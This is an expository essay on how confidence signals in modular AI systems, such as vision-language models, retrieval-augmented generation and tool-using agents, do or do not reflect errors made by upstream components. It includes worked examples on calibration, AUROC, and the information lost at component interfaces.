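# Which Component's Ignorance a Modular AI System's Uncertainty Reflects

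## Modular AI systems and how their uncertainty is measured

Many AI systems combine parts that their developers trained separately. A language model writes an answer from the output of another part, such as an image encoder, a document search engine or a calculator. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the calculation.

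In a modular AI system, an *upstream component* is a part whose output another part uses as input. The *downstream model* produces the final answer, and the *interface* is what passes from one part to the next. People who rely on such a system usually want some indication of how likely an answer is to be right. The common methods take this indication from the downstream model because it produces the answer, but the indication may not reflect a mistake made by an upstream component.

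### Three systems and what passes between their parts

Most vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, combine a language model with a separately trained image encoder, as *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes. The encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A small network called the projection layer then converts each vector to the length the language model uses for its tokens. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this process as $\mathbf{Z} = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}_v(\mathbf{I}))$, where $\mathbf{I}$ is the image, $\mathcal{E}_v$ the encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ the projection layer and $\mathbf{Z}$ the result, which the language model receives along with the question.

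*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model answering a question about a photograph incorrectly. The model was shown Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, and asked "In what country is this complex located?" It answered "In Beijing". When asked whether the picture showed Mukden Palace, it replied that this was the Forbidden City.

One of the model families in their tests is Google's Gemma 3, which rescales such a photograph to 896 × 896 pixels and divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder produces one vector for each of these 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces them to 256 vectors, and a linear projection brings each to the language model's width, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang,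 Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives that width as 2,560 for the version with 4 billion parameters. The language model therefore receives the photograph of the palace as 256 × 2,560 = 655,360 numbers.

The language model does not receive the pixels. Each of the 256 vectors is also an average over sixteen patches, so differences among those patches are lost unless the encoder has already represented them in a way that survives averaging. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, and describes a workaround in which the encoder receives several crops of the same picture.

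The successor family gives some idea of how much a narrow interface reduces performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that accept at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 image vectors, depending on the setting. Reducing the limit from 1,120 to 280 lowered the largest model's score from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics, but only from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU Pro, which consists of exam-style questions with figures. The narrower interface seems to lose mainly fine detail.

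The parts of a modular system can be trained together to varying degrees. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used one frozen image encoder for three sizes of language model and computed the image vectors in advance, so only the language model adapted. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the projection layer first, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts jointly on about a trillion more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate image encoder. It replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of the larger models with a single matrix multiplication, and Google DeepMind trained the whole model from scratch. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a general shift toward training vision and language together from the start. If that continues, fewer systems will have a clearly separate upstream component for images, though search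 engines and calculators will still be separate.

The second kind of system, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), combines a language model with a retriever, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, use the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" The retriever ranks the documents, the system puts the highest-ranked ones in the prompt with the question, and the language model answers "Old Trafford" or, incorrectly, "Wembley Stadium".

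The retriever passes text to the language model. In the notation of Soudani and colleagues, the model's input is only a query $q$ and a context $c$. It does not include the lower-ranked documents or any scores the retriever used to rank them. Because the interface is ordinary prose, a retriever and a language model can work together without having been trained together. This allowed Soudani and colleagues to test a deliberately weak retriever that returns irrelevant documents, an idealized one that always puts the right document first, and several widely used ones in between.

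The third kind, an agent, is a language model that can call other software while it works on a task. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents three tools. One was a web search that returned up to five results, each with a title, address and content. It resembles a retriever, except that the agent writes its own queries and can search again. Another was a sub-agent, a second language model that does a task the agent delegates. When an agent has to summarize *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer architecture, the sub-agent gives it a five-sentence summary and none of the paper's text. A language model that writes such a summary computes a probability for each word, but the agent does not receive those probabilities.

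The code executor has the narrowest interface. To calculate 48.2 × 7.65, for example, the agent writes a short program, and the executor runs it and returns 368.73. The executor has had no training, and nothing that happens inside it is visible from outside.

So an image arrives as 655,360 numbers and the result of a calculation as one. This somewhat overstates the difference, because many of the image's numbers are redundant and a linear projection cannot add information that the encoder did not supply. Still, image vectors have room for traces of blur or an ambiguous shape alongside the content, whereas a single number holds only its value.

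### Confidence signals

A *confidence signal* is any measure of how sure a model is of its answer. In the formulas below, $x$ is the downstream model's full input, which consists of the question and the image vectors, passages or tool output.

The simplest signal is the answer probability. The model gives each token $s_i$ a probability that depends on $x$ and on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer $\mathbf{s}$ is the product:

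$$p(\mathbf{s} \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

If "Old" has probability 0.90 and "Trafford" after it has probability 0.98, the answer has probability 0.882. Long answers have lower probabilities simply because they are products of more factors below one, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which is about 0.94 here.

Predictive entropy looks at the spread over all possible answers, not just the one that the model gave:

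$$PE(x) = -\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s} \mid x) \ln p(\mathbf{s} \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice one estimates entropy by sampling answers from the model and averaging $-\ln p(\mathbf{s} \mid x)$ over them. The same formula works on a single token's distribution. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) averages this token-level entropy over a generated sequence as a signal that takes less computation.

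Entropy over strings has an obvious flaw, which is that it counts different wordings as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore group sampled answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups $c$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{s} \in c} p(\mathbf{s} \mid x)$$

In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, predictive entropy and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", predictive entropy stays at 0.94, but semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer with probability 0.9. A second, smaller language model groups two answers together if each implies the other. Checked against 300 hand-labelled outputs, this grouping was right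 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

Later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they used the share of samples that fell into each group instead. If four of five samples give Old Trafford and one gives Wembley, the entropy is 0.72 bits on a scale from 0 to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$. If all five give the same wrong stadium, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method catches answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next and does not help with systematic error.

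Agreement between samples is a close relative. One version that Soudani and colleagues test compares every sampled answer with every other and gives each pair a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For $B$ samples its formula reduces to one minus the average similarity:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

For the same five stadium answers, if identical answers have similarity 1 and different ones 0, the disagreement is 1 − 17/25 = 0.32.

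Finally, one can measure stated confidence by asking the model to include a percentage in its reply, so that "I am 85% sure" becomes $\hat{p} = 85/100$. In a variant, one shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

All of these measures are computed from the language model's output. Answer probability, predictive entropy and the original semantic entropy use its token probabilities, while agreement, the counting version of semantic entropy and stated confidence use only the text it writes. None of the formulas include the encoder's activations, the retriever's ranking scores or the executor's internal workings, which can affect the measures only through their effect on $x$.

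### Judging whether a signal is any good

A signal is *calibrated* if its values match how often the answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Entropies are not probabilities of being right, so the definition applies to them only after they are converted into such probabilities.

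To measure the departure from this ideal, one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a system answers twenty questions:

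| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.175. Overall, the system is right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 77.5%, a difference of 0.125. The ECE is larger because it adds absolute gaps, so the system's underconfidence in the lowest bin does not offset its overconfidence in the upper two.

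A well-calibrated system's confidence may still not show which answers are wrong. If a system assigned 0.65 to each of the twenty answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the seven wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The table's signal scores 0.555, only slightly better than random. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy across 30 combinations of task and model. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so halving every confidence would make the system badly calibrated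 without changing its AUROC.

When the cases of interest are rare, many papers report the PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. If the aim is to flag wrong answers, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that a random classifier's PR-AUC equals the share of positive cases, which is 0.5 when the classes are equal and 0.09 when there is one positive for every ten negatives. A PR-AUC of 0.40 would therefore be poor if seven in twenty answers were wrong, since chance would be 0.35, but respectable if one in eleven were wrong.

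Each of these measures checks a signal against the final answer, which can be wrong for several reasons. In the palace example, the identification failed. In another example from Vo and colleagues, the model recognized a pale tussock moth in a photograph but placed it on the East Coast of North America, although the moth is native to Asia and Europe. A wrong stadium may come from a bad passage, and a wrong product from a faulty executor. In every case the user gets one answer and one number, and the number comes from the last component. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the component that computes a signal from the component whose uncertainty people take it to express, which need not be the same. The question is then which component's errors make the number fall.

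## What it means for confidence to reflect a component's ignorance

The claim that a system's confidence reflects a component's ignorance can mean at least four things, and a signal may fit one of these meanings but not the others. For example, a system that answers questions about groceries might use a label reader to transcribe the text on a package and a language model to answer from the transcription. If a customer asks how much a packet of rice weighs and the label reader misreads 350 g as 850 g, the answer is wrong even though the language model made no mistake of its own.

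### Four claims and how to test them

*Sensitivity* means the confidence signal changes when only the reader's output gets worse. Researchers can test this by damaging the transcription while keeping the question and the language model fixed, then comparing the confidence before and after.

*Discrimination* means that the signal is lower on packages the reader misread than on those it read correctly. To test this, someone has to check the transcriptions by hand, because the AUROC must be based on the reader's errors rather than on wrong final answers in general.

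*Calibration* here means that average confidence matches the accuracy of the whole system, including the reader's errors. Suppose the reader gets 80% of labels right, the language model answers correctly from 95% of correct transcriptions, and a misread label always leads to a wrong answer. The system is then right 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. A signal that averages 95% is calibrated only if the reader never errs, so the test has to run the whole system on ordinary packages, not just the language model on clean transcriptions.

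*Identification* means that one can tell from the signal which component is at fault. The test is to sort a set of failures by cause and check whether the signal predicts the cause better than guessing. A single percentage will rarely pass, since a confidence of 60% could come from a doubtful transcription or from a hard question.

Sensitivity, discrimination and calibration can each hold alone. Suppose the reader misreads 20 packages in 100, all of them products with long names, and the language model is right whenever the transcription is. Accuracy is then 0.80. Here are three possible signals:

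| Confidence signal | Changes if one damages the transcription? | AUROC for the reader's errors | Average confidence (accuracy 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | No | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 if the customer's question contains a long product name, otherwise 0.99 | No | 1.0 | 0.986 |
| 0.95 if the transcription contains garbled letters, otherwise 0.99 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The constant signal is calibrated but doesn't help find misread labels. The signal based on product names finds all of them, but only because long names happen to cause both the misreadings and the slight drop in confidence. Replacing the wrong transcriptions with correct ones would leave the confidence at 0.97. The signal based on garbled letters responds to damage, but it misses all of this reader's real mistakes because they are wrong digits with no garbling. Experiments that artificially degrade a component's output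 therefore call for caution, because a signal can respond to the artificial damage and still miss the errors the component makes in ordinary use.

Real signals come close to these extremes. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a nearly constant signal in small language models that answered without any upstream component. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, recalibrated stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement between sampled answers. But it had only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed near the average. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite case, in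 which confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

For sensitivity, Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, provide a fairly clean test. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, drew a red box around one object in each and asked five small vision-language models to pick the object from four options. On the first 300 photographs, the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 0.99 without fog to 0.22 in the thickest fog, which is about chance. Its stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Strictly speaking the signal did change, so sensitivity is better treated as a matter of degree, with the fall in accuracy as the yardstick. (The fog also degrades what the image encoder receives, and its output only as a consequence. The encoder may be working perfectly.)

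It also matters whether confidence rises or falls. When Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions about the boxed object, the models nearly always answered "No" in thick fog. As visibility dropped from 7.8 to 1.95 metres, the answer probability of one model, InternVL3.5-2B, rose from 0.89 to 0.92, while its accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

Identification has had less study, but *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of it by giving 18 models more than 3,500 questions and telling them to answer, declare the question defective or declare it beyond their ability. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model since superseded, scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognizing defective questions on knowledge tasks but 29.0 at recognizing its own limits. On reasoning tasks, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 at recognizing its limits, while the variant trained for extended reasoning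 scored zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that such training leads a model to assume a solution exists and so attribute its failures to the question. In a modular system, a component with a similar tendency would attribute its failures to upstream components whether or not they had caused them.

### Activations, expressed confidence and action

Doubt can appear in a model's internal activations, in the confidence it expresses, or in what it does, such as checking a source, adding a warning or abstaining. The four tests can give different results depending on which of these they are applied to.

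At 7.8 metres of visibility, the same Qwen3-VL model identified only 38% of the objects correctly, but its mean answer probability was 0.82 and its stated confidence was 0.90. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the model chose it 85% of the time. When the added option was "I don't know" instead, the model chose it 53% of the time. Another model, SmolVLM2, chose the unclear-image option for 96% of the photographs without fog, so choosing that option doesn't establish that a model has identified the image as the source of its uncertainty.

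In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the models' actions also didn't match their stated confidence. The models gained one point for a correct answer, lost two for a wrong one and got nothing for passing. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Some of this may be because small models cope badly with the format, but it seems unlikely that stated confidence determined whether they answered.

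A model's activations can contain information that its text lacks. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed news articles from the prompts of a model that forecasts events. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large influence, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, tracked the changes in the forecast better than the reasoning did (correlations of 0.57 and 0.22).

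A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, or even that the information is about doubt. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, probes that Ghosh and colleagues trained on early layers did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. Changing the activations and observing the model's behavior gives better evidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, computed the average difference between Gemma 3's activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They describe abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms a level of confidence and a policy then compares it with a threshold. If that is right, a model that never abstains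 may have considerable internal doubt but a very low threshold, and an experiment that measures only actions would not detect the doubt.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty depend on the boundary

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and cannot be reduced. Upstream errors can be either kind, because what counts as reducible depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

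Suppose a smudge makes it hard to tell a 3 from an 8, and that of the packages transcribed as 350 g, nine in ten really weigh 350 g and one in ten weighs 850 g. A language model that receives only the transcription can do no better than 90% confidence. More training on transcriptions will not help, so for this model the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. A system that can scan the package again may remove it in a second. If $Y$ is the true weight, $T$ the transcription and $R$ the result of a rescan, then

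$$H(Y \mid T) = I(Y; R \mid T) + H(Y \mid T, R)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is the part of it that the rescan removes on average. For packages transcribed as 350 g the total is 0.47 bits. If the second scan is always clear, all 0.47 bits are reducible for the larger system. If the ink has worn away, none are, though somebody who can telephone the manufacturer may disagree.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic is well known to depend on context, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, warns against treating the distinction as absolute. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the question concerns a second place,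 where the label equals the bit. A million more training examples leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while a single observation from the second place removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way of acquiring data. For the smudged digit, the transcriptions correspond to data from the first place, and the rescan corresponds to the observation from the second.

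The paper also shows that a model that assigns 90% confidence to every smudged 350 passes all calibration checks, so good calibration doesn't show that a rescan would be useless. Training several models on the same data and measuring their disagreement doesn't show this either. In a noisy version of the example, Young trained groups of eight small networks. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (entropy in natural-logarithm units) while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368, because the networks had all learned the same hedged prediction.

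One could object that the words should describe where uncertainty comes from, regardless of whether anyone can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats source and reducibility as separate dimensions, which seems the clearest choice for modular systems. The uncertainty about the smudged digit comes from the label and the reader, and who can reduce it is a separate matter.

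### Hard cases

A thermometer that always shows 37.0 is the hardest case for the idea that confidence could reflect a component's ignorance. Suppose a language model uses it to judge whether patients have a fever, and 30 patients in 100 do. The model answers "no fever" each time with 97% confidence and is right 70 times. The thermometer has no probabilities or competing readings to pass on, and 37.0 is a plausible temperature, so no component represents any doubt. There is ignorance here for the model's confidence to reflect only if "ignorance" means being wrong rather than being unsure.

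The tests still apply to the thermometer. If the reading is its only evidence, the model is equally confident for feverish and healthy patients, so its discrimination is at chance. Only someone who has checked the thermometer against the truth could calibrate the model, by lowering its confidence in every answer to 70%. Repeating the measurement gives 37.0 again, which is typical of a systematic rather than a statistical error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that this distinction concerns the source of uncertainty, not whether it is epistemic or aleatoric. Context can expose the fault. If a working thermometer shows exactly 37.0 for one patient in ten, the probability that it does so for ten patients in a row is $10^{-10}$, so a model that sees the whole series has good reason to doubt the eleventh reading.

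When a retriever returns an outdated document, it is not obvious that any component erred. Given the question "Who manages Manchester United?", a retriever may return a fluent article from 2012 naming Alex Ferguson. The article is relevant and was correct when it was published. Whether this counts as a retriever error depends on whether the retriever's job is to find relevant text or currently correct text, and evaluators have to decide that before measuring discrimination. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the article's date or a conflict with what the model learned in training, and either can happen when the retriever's uncertainty is low.

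An error code makes a tool's failure explicit, but it indicates a missing result rather than a doubtful one. A model that handles error codes well may still accept every wrong number that a tool returns without one. High confidence after an error code can also be justified. If the calculator fails on 48.2 × 7.65 and the language model correctly works out 368.73 by itself, it should be confident.

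When a blurred photograph of Mukden Palace comes with the question "In what country is Mukden Palace?", the name is enough to answer, so confidence should stay high however bad the picture is. Confidence that doesn't fall when a component is degraded is a fault only if the answer depends on that component. Experimenters can check whether it does by removing the component's output, as Fauzan and Surya did with a plain grey image. The small Qwen3-VL model then scored 0.26, where chance was 0.25, so their questions required the picture. Its average answer probability on the grey images was still 0.82.

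### Propagation and re-estimation

Doubt about a transcription can reach the final answer by two routes. The reader may pass on the possibility that the digit is an 8, or the language model may flag 850 g as odd for a packet that costs so little. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first route propagation and the second re-estimation. In propagation, the next component receives some usable representation of the upstream uncertainty. In re-estimation, the downstream model receives only the finished output and has to infer the risk afterwards.

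They argue that ordinary interfaces keep uncertainty from propagating because they map many internal states to one output. An agent that assigns 51% to one search query and 49% to another sends the same text as an agent that assigns 99% to the first. The recipient gets a well-formed query either way and may rely on it more than it should, which is the "laundering" in the title. They propose sending part of the upstream model's internal state as well. Xia and colleagues add the stricter condition that a later component must use the uncertainty to shape what happens next, so a retriever score that sits unread in a log has not propagated.

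Re-estimation can count as registering an error. Shi and colleagues accept that it is useful and often necessary, but say that it cannot fully recover the upstream state. That is a good reason to want propagation, but not to dismiss re-estimation. A user who wants to know which answers to check does not care how confidence was lowered, and sensitivity, discrimination and calibration are all defined without reference to how it was lowered. Propagation can also do badly on those measures, since a reader that is confidently wrong will pass its confidence along. For the stuck thermometer, only re-estimation is possible, because there is no upstream doubt to propagate.

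However, confidence produced by re-estimation reflects the model's own uncertainty about the upstream component. A model that gives low confidence to a thermometer reading of 41.5 because such fevers are rare will do so even when the thermometer is accurate. Its confidence is based on what it has learned about temperatures, so two identical outputs in identical contexts will get the same confidence, however uncertain the upstream component was about either. It therefore seems right to count re-estimation as registering an error when it passes the tests, but not as expressing the upstream component's uncertainty.

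An experiment can separate the two routes by comparing pairs of cases in which the upstream component produced the same visible output, once by a narrow margin and once with near certainty, while everything else stays the same. If the final confidence differs, some information about the upstream uncertainty must have passed through the interface. When the interface passes only text, the final confidence can differ only by chance. Image vectors are harder to interpret because the vectors for sharp and blurred images of a palace differ even if the encoder supplies no confidence score, and the language model may or may not have learned to treat that difference as a reason for doubt.

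## What a model can infer about errors it is not shown

A clinic might use a reader that transcribes handwritten digits from scanned forms and a language model that answers questions from the transcription. On one form, the patient wrote a clear 7, and the reader returns "7". On another, a smudge covers the top of the patient's 1, and the reader again returns "7". If the rest of the prompt is the same, the language model receives the same input in both cases.

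### The argument from identical outputs

Let $z$ be the upstream output and $c$ the context, which is everything else in the downstream model's input, such as the question and the patient's record. The argument has three premises:

1. The downstream model receives $z$ and $c$, and nothing else about the upstream run.
2. A correct upstream run and a mistaken one can produce the same $z$ in the same $c$.
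3. The system computes its confidence signal from $z$ and $c$ alone.

The confidence is therefore the same after the correct run and the mistaken one. Signals based on sampling, such as agreement or semantic entropy, can still vary by chance, but their distribution is the same for both runs, so the mistaken run doesn't get lower confidence on average.

Shi and colleagues also formalize their point about narrowly chosen search queries. An upstream agent has a probability distribution $\pi$ over possible outputs, and the interface $\Phi$ passes on only one of them. If $\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2)$, then $g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$ for any downstream estimator $g$. Their version covers upstream components whose uncertainty can be lost at the interface. The premises above don't require the upstream component to represent any uncertainty, so they also cover a thermometer that is stuck at 37.0.

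Whether right and wrong runs produce the same output is an empirical question. A language model could in principle catch every mistake a reader made if those mistakes always came out as garbled letters, but real errors are often harder to detect. *Large-Scale Deployment and Analytical Implications of Structured Quality Control* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that processes brain scans without a language model. Later steps use the output of earlier ones, and each step has its own quality check. In every pipeline with upstream dependencies, a non-trivial share of results passed their own check even though an earlier step had failed. Two pipelines with the same dependencies could also differ a lot in how visible those failures were, depending on how each algorithm used its inputs.

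The argument applies to any downstream model, however capable. A better model may use information in $z$ or $c$ that a worse one misses, but it can't distinguish two cases with the same $z$ and $c$. Better prompting can't either, unless the prompt adds information that differs between the two cases.

### Measuring what the interface loses

Let $Y$ be the truth (the digit that the patient wrote), $X$ the raw input (the scan) and $Z$ the upstream output. Suppose that $Z$ depends only on $X$. The reader may involve some randomness, but it has no other source of information about the digit. Then

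$$H(Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid Z)$$

To derive this, start from the definition of conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has $Z$:

$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Given $X$, $Z$ provides no further information about $Y$, so $H(Y \mid X, Z) = H(Y \mid X)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives the identity.

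$H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that the language model faces. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal observer of the scan itself, for example because the ink has run so badly that nobody could tell. $I(Y; X \mid Z)$ is what the scan contained about the digit and the transcription left out. Only this last term would shrink if the interface carried more. (When a context $c$ is present, the same identity holds with $c$ added to the conditions in every term, provided $Z$ adds nothing about $Y$ once one has both $X$ and $c$.)

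Mutual information is never negative, so $H(Y \mid Z) \geq H(Y \mid X)$, or equivalently $I(Y; Z) \leq I(Y; X)$. This is the data processing inequality, which means that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Chodrow (2017) proves it in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* by showing, with different letters, that $I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X \mid Z)$. Subtracting both sides from $H(Y)$ gives the identity again.

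To put numbers on the clinic's reader, suppose that 1 and 7 are equally common and that the reader handles them equally well. Of the scans, 90% are legible, and the reader gets 99% of these right. The other 10% are smudged, and it gets 60% of those right. A language model that sees only "7" should have confidence

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.951$$

This confidence is calibrated, since 95.1% of the digits transcribed as 7 really are 7s. But it is 35 points too high on smudged scans and about 4 points too low on legible ones.

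The remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the entropy of a 95.1% to 4.9% split, or 0.28 bits. If the reader also passes on a flag for whether the scan was legible, the language model can assign 99% or 60% accordingly, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.9 × 0.081 + 0.1 × 0.971 = 0.17 bits. Since legibility is a property of the scan, $I(Y; X \mid Z)$ must be at least the difference, 0.11 bits. It could be higher, because someone who studied a smudged scan carefully might do better than the reader.

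### How doubt can still enter

A model's confidence must be the same whenever its inputs are identical, but it doesn't have to be high. Three things seem able to make the answer reflect doubt about an upstream output: the component's average reliability, the output's implausibility in its context, and extra information about the particular case.

A model can learn an average reliability, such as the 95.1% figure, from training data in which the reader makes its usual mistakes. Language models learn by minimizing the log loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what came next. Chodrow explains that this loss is *proper*, meaning that the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true conditional probability given the available information. If 95.1% of the transcribed 7s in the training data are correct, the best prediction is 95.1%.

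A model cannot learn this way if it has trained only on correct upstream outputs. In its training data a transcribed 7 is always a 7, so the best prediction is 100%, and assigning 95.1% would add 0.07 bits of loss per example with no benefit. Developers could easily produce data like this by using human-checked transcriptions or documents chosen because they contain the answer. With the real reader, a model that assigns 99.9% has an average loss of 0.49 bits, compared with 0.28 for one that assigns 95.1%. The model has no basis for the correction unless it has learned from general text that handwriting readers confuse 1s and 7s, or someone puts the error rate in the prompt. A learned average also goes out of date when the clinic replaces the reader, and even an accurate one gives every "7" the same confidence, so it doesn't help find the wrong ones.

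Context can make an output implausible. Suppose the patient's record makes a 7 only 5% likely before anyone looks at the form. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that a transcribed 7 is correct should be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.951}{0.05 \times 0.951 + 0.95 \times 0.049} = 0.505$$

Nothing in the reader's output indicates an error, yet confidence falls from 95% to about 50%. For patients with such a record, confidence separates correct from incorrect transcriptions very well overall, with an AUROC of 0.95, because most of the reader's mistakes turn an expected 1 into a surprising 7.

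The same record makes errors in the other direction hard to detect. When the reader returns "1" for one of these patients, the model should be 99.7% confident, including when the patient wrote a 7 and the reader missed it. Errors that produce an expected value are the hardest to notice this way, and in a clinic the unexpected value may be the one that matters. Implausibility also lowers confidence in unusual readings that are correct, which make up about half of the transcribed 7s here.

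Extra information about the particular case can be a legibility flag, the reader's own probability, or a second reading of the scan. If the reader supplied its probabilities for both digits, a system could also work out its answer under each and sum over the two. The flag alone gives an AUROC of 0.88 for the reader's errors when the digits are equally common, where the transcription alone gives 0.5. It is also the only item in the example that allows two identical transcriptions with identical records to receive different confidence:

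| What the language model has | Confidence in "7" if the scan is legible | Confidence in "7" if the scan is smudged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Transcription and record | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Transcription and flag | 99.0% | 60.0% |
| Transcription, record and flag | 83.9% | 7.3% |

With both the record and the flag, the model should conclude that a smudged "7" is most likely a 1.

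How much doubt can a model recover from an ordinary output? Shi and colleagues provide one estimate. They had a small language model answer questions with a web search tool, sampled 20 answers to each, and labelled a question as uncertain if the meanings of the answers were widely spread. A predictor that saw only the final answer could identify the uncertain cases with an AUROC of 0.618. So the answers did give something away, but not much. (The labels describe how unsure the upstream model was, not whether it was wrong.)

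### Richer interfaces and feature collapse

The argument may seem irrelevant to images because two different photographs will almost never produce the same 655,360 numbers. A right and a wrong run therefore hardly ever yield the same $z$, and the differences could include traces of a smudge or blur.

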